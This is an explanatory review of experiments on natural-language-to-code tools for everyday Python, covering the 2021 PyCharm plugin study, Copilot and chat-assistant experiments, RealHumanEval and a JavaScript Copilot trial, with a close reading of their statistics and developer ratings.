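# Natural-language-to-code tools in everyday Python programming: the evidence on speed, correctness and developers' own reports

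## What the tools do and how their help is measured

Natural-language-to-code tools take a plain-language description of a programming step and return code for it. They come as code editor plugins, suggestions that appear while the programmer types, chat windows, and agents that edit and run whole projects.

In the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, 62% of the 14,428 people who answered a question about AI tools at work were favourable to them. *In-IDE Code Generation from Natural Language* (Xu, Vasilescu and Neubig, 2021), the first controlled experiment on a natural-language-to-code tool in Python, found no statistically significant gain in speed or correctness. The two results are five years and several generations of tools apart, so they do not contradict each other outright. Later findings are also mixed. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh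 and colleagues, 2026) reviews some studies that report gains and others that report a slowdown.

### One request, two ways to answer it

A programmer types "sort list x in reverse order". The model that Xu and colleagues tested can return this line:

`x.sort(reverse=True)`

Anyone fluent in Python could type that in a few seconds. The tool is for programmers who know the next step but cannot recall how to write it in Python, or would rather not look it up.

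Tools can produce such an answer in two ways. In code generation, a trained model writes new code from the request. In code retrieval, a search engine finds existing code written for a similar purpose, often in a Stack Overflow answer. Xu and colleagues put both in one plugin. In one of their examples, the request was to open a file called `f.txt` in write mode. The generation model returned `f = open('f.txt', 'w')`, which is correct. The top retrieved snippet opened a different file, `users.txt`, in append mode and then wrote a user name into it. It was written for a different problem, so a programmer would have to remove code and change names before using it.

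Generated code fits the request more closely, but it can contain errors that are easy to miss. When asked to remove the first column of a data table, the model left out `axis=1`, the argument that makes the pandas data library look for a column rather than a row. The faulty line differs from a correct one by a few characters, and a programmer who needed help with the command may well not notice.

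### From small models to coding agents

Code editors have offered completions since at least 1996, when Microsoft introduced IntelliSense, which looked up the names that could legally come next. In the 2000s researchers built systems that used grammars and templates to turn English into Java or Python, but these handled only a narrow range of requests.

Neural networks seemed able to handle a wider range of requests, but they needed examples of English matched with code. A shortage of high-quality pairs was seriously limiting the whole field at the time. Stack Overflow contained many, but they were hard to pick out of long discussions. *Learning to Mine Aligned Code and Natural Language Pairs from Stack Overflow* (2018) describes a model that learns from a small number of hand-labelled examples to identify which code in an answer matches the question, using the snippet's structure and its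 fit with the wording. The generation model in the 2021 plugin came out of this line of work. It was trained on Stack Overflow questions and answers and official documentation, and it returned a short snippet for one request at a time, without taking account of the rest of the programmer's file.

The next development, Codex, removed the need for matched pairs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) at the AI company OpenAI built it by further training GPT language models on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, a site where many programmers store and share their projects. They described the work in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. A programmer writes a function's name and a sentence describing what it should do, and Codex continues the file by writing the function. A version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, which was released as a technical preview in June 2021 and to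 everyone a year later. Early Copilot was an autocomplete assistant, which suggests code at the cursor as the programmer types.

ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and popularized chat assistants, in which the programmer describes a problem, reads the reply and copies the code into the project. From 2023, editors such as Cursor put the chat beside the code and let the model read and change the project directly. Coding agents arrived in 2024 and 2025. In the workflow Michels and colleagues describe, the developer states a task, and the agent reads the project, edits files, runs the tests and tries again until the task is done or it needs a person to step in.

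The same product name can refer to different tools over time. "Codex" was a model in 2021 and is now also the name of OpenAI's coding agent. Copilot began as autocomplete, and by 2026 developers name it among the agents they use. A 2022 experiment on Copilot therefore tested a very different tool from today's Copilot, so the year of a study matters at least as much as the product name in its title.

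By late 2026, coding agents and chat assistants are about equally common. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 66% of respondents who use AI work with coding agents and 63% with chatbots. Of those who use coding assistants or agents, 73% do so daily. The most common uses are generating code in areas the developer already knows (67%) and debugging (61%), while only 20% use AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that 59% of the 1,100 people it polled in April 2026 use agents at work, up from 31% in the 2025 survey. Most (63%) rarely or never let an agent run entirely by itself.

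A difference of a few points in these percentages, whether between two years or two kinds of tool, means little. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. Stack Overflow also reworded its question on AI use in 2026. But the broad trend is hardly in doubt. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of developers used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025.

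### What counts as everyday Python

"Everyday Python" here means the small and medium-sized jobs that a working programmer, analyst or researcher might finish in one sitting. Xu and colleagues drew up a useful list. They looked for modules that three online teaching sites had in common, then checked that each topic also drew many highly rated questions on Stack Overflow. They ended with seven kinds of task:

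- basic Python, such as sorting values or converting dates between time zones
- reading, changing and writing text files and CSV files (plain-text tables)
- copying and renaming files and folders
- web scraping, which means extracting text, tables or images from web pages
- small web servers, and programs that send requests to them
- data analysis and simple machine learning
- plots and charts

In one of their tasks, the programmer receives a file of shampoo sales and must draw a scatter plot of a set size, with purple points, specified font sizes, dates in a given format, and a horizontal axis that includes the dates missing from the data. The task is conceptually simple, and most of the work is finding out which command controls which detail. A tool should be able to help with that.

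The list also matches what people do with Python. In JetBrains' *Python Developers Survey 2024 Results*, which drew more than 30,000 responses, 49% of those who use Python as their main language used it for data analysis, 48% for web development, 42% for machine learning, 28% for web scraping and 26% for system administration. Work inside a large codebase that many people have maintained for years is different, because much of the difficulty lies in understanding existing code. Results from one setting may therefore not carry over to the other.

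### Measuring time, correctness and opinion

Completion time is the time from starting a task to submitting it, but researchers have to decide how to treat breaks. Xu and colleagues started the clock at the first keystroke and stopped it when the participant uploaded the final program. They subtracted declared pauses and any stretch of two minutes or more without keyboard or mouse activity. That rule removes coffee breaks, but it also removes real work, such as three minutes spent reading a difficult page of documentation without touching the keyboard or mouse. Unfinished tasks have no completion time, which can also distort the comparison. If a tool helps weaker programmers finish tasks they would otherwise abandon, their slow times enter only the tool's average, and the tool looks worse than it is. This is a selection effect, because the tasks in the comparison differ systematically from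 those left out.

Correctness is how far the finished program does what the task asked. An early measure counted the words and symbols a program shared with a model answer, which can favour a wrong program over a right one. In the sorting example, `x.sort(reverse=False)` is almost identical to the model answer but sorts the list the wrong way round, while `x = sorted(x, reverse=True)` looks rather different but leaves `x` in the right order. Chen and colleagues found that overlap scores for correct and incorrect programs were hard to tell apart, and instead used unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and check the outputs.

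Tests suit small functions with one right output, but a marking scheme works better for a chart. Markers scored the shampoo task out of ten, giving two points for running without errors, two for saving the right kind of image, and one each for six details such as the plot size and the handling of missing dates. They did not know which programs came from people with the plugin, so their hopes for it could not influence the scores. A scheme like this gives credit for partial success, whereas a test suite usually fails a program with one small fault, so "correctness" can mean different things in different studies.

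Self-report is the programmer's own account, given either as a rating ("good", on a scale from very bad to very good) or as an estimate ("this saved me an hour"). Only an estimate can be checked against measured time. Ratings are good evidence about the experience of using a tool but weak evidence about speed, because a programmer may sincerely rate a tool highly when it saved no time. People also value less typing, less tedium and fewer web searches.

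### Making a fair comparison

Measuring how much a tool helps requires a control condition, in which some tasks or people go without the tool. Participants in the control condition rarely work without any help. In the 2021 experiment they had a web browser in both conditions, so the plugin was compared with ordinary web search, a much stricter test than a comparison with memory alone. Developers' usual sources of help have changed since then. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 83% of respondents said they search online for answers and 70% said they ask an AI. A control condition without AI now takes away part of the normal method of people who use it.

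Comparisons can also mislead when programmers choose for themselves whether to use the tool. Keen or skilled programmers may choose it more often, which mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of being keen or skilled. Programmers may also turn to AI only for easy tasks, or only when stuck. Random assignment solves this because skill and difficulty then differ between work done with and without the tool only by chance, and researchers can estimate how much chance could have affected the result.

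Researchers can compare groups or compare each person with themselves. In a between-group design, some people work with the tool and others without it. Everyone can do the same task, but differences in ability add a lot of noise. In a within-person design, each participant works both ways. Xu and colleagues did this with pairs of tasks, randomly choosing which task in each pair a participant did with the plugin and which without. After adjusting for experience and task, the standard deviation between participants (a typical distance from the average) was still about 25 minutes per task, so a five-minute saving would be hard to detect by comparing groups.

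A within-person design needs two different tasks, because nobody can solve the same problem twice as if for the first time, and one task may be harder than the other. People also learn and tire as they go, which can affect how they do on the second task.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference"

Every experiment gives an estimate, and a repeat with other people would give a somewhat different one. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary. From it comes the confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. The usual 95% interval is approximately

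estimate ± 1.96 × standard error

Xu and colleagues estimated that the plugin added 15.76 seconds to a task, with a standard error of 196.11 seconds. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about six minutes faster to nearly seven minutes slower. Because the interval includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant at the customary 5% level, which means that if the plugin had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance more than one time in twenty. The interval also includes a saving or a loss of five minutes, either of which would matter a good deal on tasks that the researchers expected to take roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The experiment therefore left open whether the plugin helped, hurt or did nothing.

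Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With a standard error of 196 seconds, a true saving of five minutes per task would reach significance only about one time in three. The saving would have to be about nine minutes for the study to have the customary 80% chance of detecting it. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that 31 participants might be too few to reveal small effects.

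Good evidence that a tool makes no practical difference would be a narrow confidence interval that includes zero, say from 30 seconds faster to 30 seconds slower. A narrow interval requires many more people or tasks than a wide one. A statistically significant result also needs to be checked for practical importance, because a very large study can detect a saving of ten seconds that no programmer would notice.

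## The 2021 PyCharm experiment

In 2020, researchers judged code generation models mainly by how closely the output overlapped with a reference answer. Xu, Vasilescu, Neubig and two colleagues built one of the best-scoring models and described it in *Incorporating External Knowledge through Pre-training for Natural Language to Code Generation* (2020). They trained it on about 100,000 pairs of English and Python mined from Stack Overflow, plus official documentation, and then on 2,179 hand-annotated pairs. It beat the previous best overlap score by up to 2.2 percentage points.

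Xu and colleagues gave the model to programmers and timed them, because a better overlap score does not show that anyone will finish a chart or a file-handling script sooner. The researchers expected the tool to make people faster without making their programs worse.

### The plugin

The researchers built their tool as a plugin for PyCharm, a popular Python code editor. Participants who wanted help pressed a keyboard shortcut to open a small box at the cursor, then typed a request in English. The plugin listed up to seven snippets from the generation model, followed by up to seven from Stack Overflow. Choosing a snippet inserted it at the cursor, where participants could edit it.

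To retrieve snippets, the plugin added the word "Python" to the request, searched Stack Overflow through Bing, and extracted the code from the top three answers on each page. It listed the generated snippets first because the retrieved ones were much longer, and people might rarely have scrolled past them. Xu and colleagues chose the number seven by judgement and later found that the most relevant snippets were usually among the top three, so participants had more to read than they needed.

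The generation model worked best when the user wrote a full command and put variable names between special quotation marks. People used to typing a few keywords into a search engine had to learn to write this way.

### The participants and their tasks

Xu and colleagues recruited participants through university contacts and the freelance marketplace Upwork, and offered five dollars per task. Applicants rated their own experience from 1 to 5, and 64 gave themselves at least a 3 for Python. The final analysis covers 31 people, of whom 12 were software engineers, 11 were computer science students, 2 were researchers and 6 had other occupations.

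The experiment had 14 tasks, two in each of seven categories. Everyone did the basic Python tasks and the file tasks, plus both tasks in each of the two categories, out of the other five, where they had reported the most experience. Each person therefore did eight tasks, four of them in basic Python and file handling.

Participants were randomly assigned the plugin for one task in each pair. One participant might draw the scatter plot of shampoo sales with it and then a figure with three bar charts without it, while another used it only for the bar charts. Every task was therefore done both with and without the plugin, so hard tasks did not put the plugin at a disadvantage. The plugin was as likely to come first as second, so practice and tiredness did not systematically favour either condition.

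Participants worked remotely on a virtual machine with PyCharm and Firefox installed. The machine recorded what they typed and which pages they visited. Participants made a median of three web searches per task with the plugin and four without it. After adjusting for person, task and experience, Xu and colleagues estimated that the plugin was associated with 2.8 fewer searches per task. So the plugin replaced some web searching, but participants still used the browser.

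The researchers assembled the scatter plot task from popular Stack Overflow questions, such as how to change the size of a figure or save it as an image. Participants working on it typed requests like "plt create figure with size", "scatter plot purple" and "save plot as image". Each request dealt with one detail, and the participant still had to read the data, fill in the missing dates and fit the pieces together.

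The marking scheme treated the details similarly, with six of the ten points going to single details. A program that was perfect except for the missing dates and the date format would have scored eight. One point in the results below is therefore worth roughly one detail of the specification. The researchers automated parts of the marking, for example with tests for tasks that had a single right output.

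Building tasks from popular questions made them realistic, but it also made them easier for people without the plugin. An ordinary web search will usually find the answer quickly if a question has been asked and answered many times on Stack Overflow.

### The regression

Xu and colleagues could have compared the average time with the plugin to the average time without it. But some people are much faster than others, and some tasks take much longer than others. They therefore fitted a mixed-effects regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of the plugin while allowing for differences between people and between tasks:

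`completion_time = experience + uses_plugin + (1|user) + (1|task)`

The formula is shorthand and leaves out the numbers that the regression estimates. With those filled in, and time in seconds, it becomes:

time = 3,984.51 − 195.62 × experience + 15.76 × plugin + person + task + remainder

- `experience` is the participant's own rating, from 1 to 5, for that category of task. Each extra point went with about 196 seconds less, although the standard error was 183 seconds, so even this effect is uncertain.
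- `uses_plugin` is 1 when the plugin was on and 0 when it was off. The number in front of it is the estimated effect of the plugin.
- `(1|user)` gives each person a separate baseline, so that someone who is slow at everything does not distort the comparison. *Fitting Linear Mixed-Effects Models using lme4* (2014), which describes software for fitting such models, calls this a random intercept.
- `(1|task)` does the same for each task. The standard deviation between tasks was about 18 minutes.

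The remainder is the variation these terms do not explain, such as one person getting stuck for half an hour on a task that most people found easy. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 23 minutes for it. Comparing people with themselves removes the differences between fast and slow programmers but not this variation, which is the main reason the estimates are so uncertain.

The table gives the results for three outcomes. The "Without plugin" column gives the regression's prediction for someone with an experience rating of 4, a sensible reference point because people mostly worked in areas they knew well. For time, this is 3,984.51 − 4 × 195.62, or about 3,200 seconds.

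| Outcome | Without plugin | Plugin effect | Standard error | 95% interval | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time (seconds) | 3,202 | +15.76 | 196.11 | −369 to +400 | 549 |
| Score (out of 10) | 6.2 | +0.44 | 0.30 | −0.15 to +1.03 | 0.84 |
| Lines of code | 24.7 | +4.16 | 1.91 | +0.4 to +7.9 | 5.3 |

The estimated effect on time is very close to zero. Sixteen seconds is about half a percent of a task that took 53 minutes. The researchers had expected 15 to 40 minutes.

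Scores were slightly higher with the plugin, by 0.44 points, which is less than half the value of one detail in the scatter-plot task. If the plugin had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in seven. The median scores differed by more, at 7 with the plugin and 6 without it, but medians don't account for who did which task.

The only statistically significant difference was that programs written with the plugin were about four lines longer. Xu and colleagues called the effect quite small, and I would not make much of it either.

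The experiment tested four outcomes, the fourth of which was a measure of how many branches and loops a program contains. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is nearly one in five. Longer code is also not inherently better or worse.

Xu and colleagues found similar results with a second regression, which separates differences in experience between people from differences between one person's stronger and weaker areas. In this version, the plugin effect was 14.47 seconds and, as before, 0.44 points.

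### What "inconclusive" means here

The paper's abstract calls the results on productivity and correctness "inconclusive", but its introduction states that tasks with the plugin were "neither completed faster nor more correctly" on average. The abstract's wording is better, because programs written with the plugin did score higher on average and it is unclear whether that was luck. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists the introduction's mistake, treating an inconclusive result as no difference, among 25 common misinterpretations of statistics.

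Confidence intervals make such mistakes less likely. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of studies on how people read statistics, found that readers who see intervals make fewer flat statements that an effect is present or absent. The 2021 paper gives standard errors instead, but the usual formula turns them into the intervals in the table above. For scores:

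0.44 ± 1.96 × 0.30 = −0.15 to +1.03 points

The interval for time runs from about 12% faster to 12% slower, relative to the 3,202 seconds a task took without the plugin. It is almost centred on zero, so the data don't indicate whether the plugin saves or adds time. The interval for scores includes a gain as large as one whole detail in the scatter-plot task, but hardly any loss. The evidence on correctness therefore favours a small benefit but is not strong enough to establish one.

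Statistical power shows how large an effect had to be for this experiment to detect it reliably. An estimate is significant here if it is more than 384 seconds (1.96 standard errors) from zero. If the plugin really saved exactly 384 seconds, half of the estimates from repeated experiments would fall below that threshold, so the power would be only 50%.

For 80% power, the true effect has to be large enough that 80% of the estimates pass the threshold, as MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains. In a bell curve, 80% of the area lies above a point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. The true effect therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero, and the same multiplier appears in the World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs*. For completion time this gives the nine minutes or so mentioned earlier:

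2.8 × 196.11 ≈ 549 seconds, or 17% of 3,202 seconds

If the plugin had halved completion times, the experiment would almost certainly have detected the saving, which would have been more than eight standard errors. A 25% saving would have reached statistical significance about 98% of the time, but a 10% saving (320 seconds) would have done so only about 37% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a 10% saving would have required about 90 participants instead of 31.

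The experiment is therefore inconclusive only about modest effects. It is good evidence against a large time saving from this plugin, for these people and tasks, but it cannot distinguish a 10% saving from no saving or a 10% loss.

A large time saving seems to have been unlikely, because participants inserted only 397 snippets, a little over three per plugin task. Each snippet would have had to save about a minute and a half to cut the time on a task by 10%. If each one saved 20 seconds, a user might well notice and appreciate it, but the total would be about a minute in a 53-minute task, which an experiment of this size had almost no chance of detecting.

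### What participants thought of it

At the end, participants rated their overall experience with the plugin from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Fifteen were neutral, fifteen were at least somewhat positive, and one was somewhat negative.

Xu and colleagues describe developers' experience as "largely positive" in the abstract, and in conference slides from 2022 they wrote that users in general liked the plugin. This is fair for the 16 people who had a positive or negative view, since 15 of them were positive, but those 15 made up only 48% of everyone who gave a rating. It would be more exact to say that hardly anyone disliked the plugin, and that as many people were indifferent to it as liked it.

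The written comments help explain the ratings. Eleven participants said the plugin helped them find code they knew but could not fully remember, and one of them described such code as "on the tip of my tongue". Ten liked being able to stay in the editor. One found the plugin "faster and less disruptive" than searching by hand. That comment is about a single search, so it need not conflict with the measured times for whole tasks.

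The complaints were mostly about quality. Eleven people wanted better snippets, and one said they could rarely use a snippet without changing it. Nine wanted explanations, documentation or examples next to the code. One of them still had to search the web to find out what a snippet did, which would use up some of the time the plugin saved. Others wanted the plugin to take account of the code they were working on, or to let them refine a request in conversation. Chat assistants and coding agents later provided both.

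One participant said the plugin saved them from having to visit Stack Overflow for simple jobs, such as going through the files in a folder. It didn't help them with data processing or machine learning, where they had to read the full documentation anyway. If that was typical, the plugin may have saved time on some kinds of task and wasted it on others, which the average effect could hide. The experiment was too small to check this, because the five more specialised categories had only about 25 assigned tasks each on average.

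These counts are approximate because a single researcher sorted the comments into themes. Some of the people least likely to be enthusiastic are also missing from the ratings.

### How well the design holds up

Xu and colleagues found in the logs that eight people never used the plugin, although it was available and they had been instructed to use it. They removed all eight from the analysis, so these people are not among the 31. Removing people after random assignment can ruin a comparison between two separate groups, because the people who remain in one group may no longer resemble those in the other. The damage is smaller here because each of the eight had worked in both conditions, so removing them took away tasks from both sides of the comparison.

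Keeping the eight people who never used the plugin would not have revealed a hidden benefit either. Their results on tasks with and without it would differ only by chance, so including them would tend to pull the estimate towards zero. With them removed, the published estimate describes only people who were willing to use the plugin at least once, whereas a company deciding whether to install it would want to know the effect on everyone. Their removal affects the ratings more. If none of the eight would have given a positive rating, including them would have made the positive share 15 out of 39, or 38%.

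Because participants worked in their strongest areas, the result is harder to apply to others. Xu and colleagues warned that novices, or programmers outside their own field, might get different results, but it is not obvious whether they would benefit more or less. People who don't already know the commands have more to gain from a tool that supplies them, but they might be worse at choosing the right snippet. Several participants thought the plugin was useful only to people with enough background to recognise it.

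The experiment also put the plugin at some disadvantage. Participants were new to it, and one said it became useful only towards the end, after some practice in phrasing requests. The researchers also asked participants to send back each snippet after editing it, which nobody would do in ordinary work. If sending each of the 303 snippets they received took five seconds, this would have added about 13 seconds to the average plugin task, nearly as much as the estimated slowdown. But the interval around that estimate is almost 13 minutes wide, so correcting for the extra time would not change the conclusion.

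A more serious limitation was that the generation model had no access to the surrounding code. A request such as "save dataframe to csv" does not include the dataframe's variable name, so the programmer had to add it to the request or correct the snippet afterwards. This is a weakness of the tool rather than the experiment, but it limits how far the result applies to later tools, which read the file or the whole project.

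In *The Good, the Bad, and the Missing*, Shin, Wei and colleagues (2023) retrained a model of the same design on new examples and tested it on machine learning tasks. They checked samples of its output by hand and found that between 12% and 30% of the programs were correct, depending on the type of task. They then gave 12 graduate students 20 tasks, providing code from this model and a newer one for half of the tasks. The students used 62% of the right library functions with the generated code and 51% without it, a statistically significant difference. They were also about 7% faster with the code, but that difference was not statistically significant. Even a mostly wrong program could help them find the right function, but they had to spend time repairing it.

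That fits the 2021 results, where scores tended to rise but times did not change. The support is weak, though, because 12 people are too few to rule out a modest time saving, and using the right functions is a looser standard than writing a working program.

Both experiments tested models that are far behind current ones. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a review of coding assistants, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) excluded everything published before 2023 as predating the period of assistants built on large language models. That cut-off is reasonable for estimating the size of the effect today, but the 2021 experiment remains useful for its method, and later researchers have reused some of its tasks to test newer tools.

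## Copilot and chat assistants on short Python tasks

The 2021 experiment left open whether a stronger model would save time on the same kind of work. Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022) tested this with an early version of GitHub Copilot in *Expectation vs. Experience*. They had reason to expect a better result, because Copilot's model, Codex, could solve 29% of a set of unseen Python problems on the first attempt, compared with 3% for TabNine, a completion tool widely used at the time. Copilot also used the surrounding code, unlike the 2021 plugin.

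The study used three tasks from the 2021 set. The easy task was to delete the first and last columns of a CSV file, the medium one to extract every link from a web page, and the hard one to make a simpler version of the shampoo sales chart. There were 24 participants, all but one of them university students. Each did one task with Copilot and a different one with Intellisense, the standard completion feature in the Visual Studio Code editor. They could search the web in both conditions and had 20 minutes per task.

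Participants finished in an average of 9:18 minutes with Copilot and 10:23 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.53). They failed to finish five times with Copilot and twice without it, which could also easily be chance. Of the 24 participants, 19 still preferred Copilot.

### What the averages leave out

The paper lists every individual time, and five of the six task averages match them. The exception is Intellisense on the hard task, where the paper gives an average of 13:36 but the six finished runs average 15:12. The paper's figure omits one run of 23:13, as does the overall Intellisense average of 10:23. The run's length can't explain the omission, because the average includes another run of 22:42. Including the missing run raises the overall Intellisense average to 10:58 and Copilot's advantage from 65 to 100 seconds.

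A larger problem with the case for Copilot is that the averages cover only finished runs, and Copilot users had more unfinished ones. A simple remedy is to count every unfinished run as 20 minutes.

| How the runs are counted | Copilot | Intellisense | Copilot's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average as printed | 9:18 | 10:23 | 1:05 |
| Average with the missing run restored | 9:18 | 10:58 | 1:40 |
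| Unfinished runs counted as 20:00 | 11:31 | 11:43 | 0:12 |
| The same, with longer runs also cut to 20:00 | 11:31 | 11:28 | −0:03 |
| Median of all 24 runs | 11:07 | 11:43 | 0:36 |

Most of Copilot's advantage disappears. The comparison still somewhat favors Copilot, because it had more unfinished runs and those would have taken longer than 20 minutes. The median stays the same however long they would have taken.

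If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval around the 12-second advantage runs from nearly four minutes faster to about three and a half minutes slower. As a percentage, the interval is 33% faster to 29% slower, more than twice as wide as in the 2021 experiment. The Copilot result is therefore weaker evidence of "no difference" than the plugin result, even though both papers report no statistically significant difference.

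The failure counts also depend on how strictly the 20-minute limit is applied. Three runs that the paper counts as finished took longer than that, one with Copilot and two with Intellisense. Counting them as failures would give six for Copilot and four for Intellisense.

Copilot users seem to have had more trouble with the harder tasks. On the easy task, seven of the eight Copilot users finished in under eight minutes, and the eighth took 20 minutes and 12 seconds. All five Copilot failures came on the medium and hard tasks. In three of these failures, Copilot suggested faulty code and the participant got stuck trying to repair it.

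Participants rated Copilot's code 6.16 out of 7 for helpfulness, against 4.45 for Intellisense, and 23 of the 24 found Copilot more helpful. But only ten felt more confident about its code. In 2021, about half of the participants had been neutral about the plugin. Participants clearly liked Copilot, the stronger tool, but any effect on their speed was too small or too variable to detect with 24 people.

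### Counting finished features

Weber, Brandmaier and colleagues (2024), in *Significant Productivity Gains through Programming with Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of unfinished runs by setting a fixed time and measuring how much people got done. The experiment had 24 participants and three Python tasks: analysing the text of a website, transforming a CSV file of car production figures, and adding text to a PDF template.

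Each participant did one task with only a web browser for help, one with the browser and Copilot, and one with the browser and a GPT-3 chat panel inside the editor. The researchers rotated the combinations of task and tool and allowed about 15 minutes per task. They split every task into small requirements, some of which built on earlier ones, so that participants could not just pick the easy parts.

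Participants implemented about 65% more requirements per minute with either assistant than with the browser alone. The difference between the three conditions was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the effect size was small (Kendall's W = 0.137). Kendall's W measures how consistently the participants' results ranked the three conditions, from 0 (no consistency) to 1 (the same order for everyone). If the two assistants did equally well, a W of 0.137 implies that roughly seven of the 24 participants got more done per minute with the browser than with a given assistant.

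A few very fast people can raise an average, so the average gain can be large even when W is small. One participant with a lot of AI experience finished in three and a half minutes with Copilot and in under three with the chat assistant. Dividing by time gives that person about five times the score of someone who implements the same requirements in 15 minutes. Another participant copied the description, let Copilot write most of the code, didn't check it thoroughly, and finished in just under four minutes.

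One of the paper's charts marks both assistants as better than the browser at p < 0.001, which is hard to reconcile with an overall p-value of 0.037. The two results could both be correct, because the pairwise test also accounts for the size of each person's difference. But the overall test is safer to rely on, and it suggests a real but inconsistent gain.

The assistants had no measurable effect on correctness (p = 0.728, W = 0.013). In 14 of the browser runs, 12 of the Copilot runs and 13 of the chat runs, every requirement the participant implemented passed its tests. This measure ignores requirements that a participant never reached, so it doesn't show whether the whole task was completed. At least half of the runs in each condition had perfect scores, which also left little room for improvement.

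Participants' ratings of their own efficiency in the three conditions were much more consistent than their measured output. W was 0.528 for the ratings, nearly four times the value for output. Some participants who felt more efficient with an assistant probably got no more done.

### RealHumanEval and stronger models

Both of these experiments tested tools from the GPT-3 family. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) varied the strength of the model within one experiment to test whether models that score higher on benchmarks also help people more. One such benchmark is HumanEval, the set of Python problems that OpenAI published with Codex.

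The 243 participants, 80% of them computer science students, worked in a code editor on a website. A control group of 39 had no AI. The others had either autocomplete or a chat window, using one of four models: CodeLlama-7b, the larger CodeLlama-34b, GPT-3.5, or GPT-4o, which was available only as chat. After a practice task, participants had 35 minutes to solve as many problems as they could from a set of seven. The study used 17 problems in all, including short algorithm puzzles, changes to existing code, and transformations of data tables. The assistants had no access to the problem description unless the participant provided it.

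People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. The table shows how much each model changed that average, with autocomplete and chat combined. The intervals are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's p-values, and the paper reports no p-value for CodeLlama-7b.

| Model | Change in time per task | Relative change | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 2.5% slower | – |
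| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 16% faster | −145 to +17 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 20% faster | −152 to −4 seconds |
| GPT-4o | −60 seconds | 15% faster | −131 to +11 seconds |

Only the GPT-3.5 saving is statistically significant, but its interval overlaps almost completely with GPT-4o's, so this doesn't show that GPT-3.5 is better. The GPT-4o result is also less reliable than the others because the researchers added that group after the model came out and could not randomly assign people to it along with everyone else.

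Model strength did matter among the weaker models. Among people who used chat, those with CodeLlama-34b were 22.8% faster than those with CodeLlama-7b (95% interval 2.8% to 38.7%). The larger model scored 19% higher on the HumanEval benchmark. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster (−11.2% to 24.6%). Mozannar and colleagues suggest that, beyond some point, benchmark gains may stop helping users in practice. The interval is too wide to establish this, since it includes a further gain of almost 25%. But some levelling off would make sense on problems that take six or seven minutes, because people still have to read the problem, explain it to the assistant and check the answer.

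None of the models significantly increased the number of tasks that people completed. People completed an average of 3.6 tasks at 358 seconds each, which accounts for only about 22 of the 35 minutes. Much of the remaining time presumably went into tasks that participants skipped or did not finish, which the time per completed task excludes. The savings in the table may therefore be too high, for the same reason that the printed Copilot average was too low. Mozannar and colleagues offer a different explanation for the lack of a significant increase, that the session was too short for faster work to add up to another finished task. They did find that people with AI attempted more tasks.

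The effect also seems to depend on the kind of problem. With AI, participants were 26.3% faster at transforming data tables and 17.1% faster at editing existing code, but 11.4% slower at algorithm puzzles. This evidence is only suggestive, according to the paper. Still, the table problems resemble everyday Python much more than the puzzles do, so the overall average may understate the benefit for ordinary data work.

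### Preferences did not follow performance

RealHumanEval also found that CodeLlama-34b had the worst reception of the models tested. Participants accepted 5% of its autocomplete suggestions, compared with 9% for CodeLlama-7b and 15% for GPT-3.5. They rated its helpfulness 3.3 out of 10, compared with 4.19 for CodeLlama-7b. Yet people using CodeLlama-34b spent 64 seconds less per task than the control group, while people using CodeLlama-7b spent 10 seconds more.

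The comments suggest why. In more than half of the responses about CodeLlama-34b, participants complained that it lacked context, for example when it suggested code in the wrong programming language. Its chat version also took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. These problems are annoying, but they don't necessarily add much time to a task that lasts several minutes.

The difference in acceptance rates between the two CodeLlama models was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). Participants rated chat significantly more helpful than autocomplete (p < 0.001), although they performed about equally well with the chat and autocomplete versions of the same model.

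These results give little reason to treat acceptance rates as a measure of time saved, although companies can collect them from every user without running an experiment.

### The 55.8% result

The best-known figure in this field comes from a JavaScript experiment, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 professional programmers through Upwork in May and June 2022 and randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. Both groups could search the web and use Stack Overflow. Two of the four authors worked at GitHub, which sells Copilot, and a third worked at GitHub's owner, Microsoft.

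The task was to write a simple HTTP server, a program that reads a request for a file and returns either the file or the right error code. Participants could see the 12 tests their program had to pass. Timing started when they received their copy of the project and stopped when they first submitted a version that passed all 12.

Participants who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%, or from about half an hour saved to well over two hours. Copilot therefore very likely saved time on this task, but the size of the saving is uncertain.

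Unfinished runs are less of a worry here than in the Python experiment. In each group, 35 people completed both the task and the survey, while 10 in the Copilot group and 15 in the control group did not. If the missing people were slow, including them would probably have increased Copilot's advantage. Five people in the Copilot group also started without it because they had not completed the sign-up, which would tend to make the measured effect smaller.

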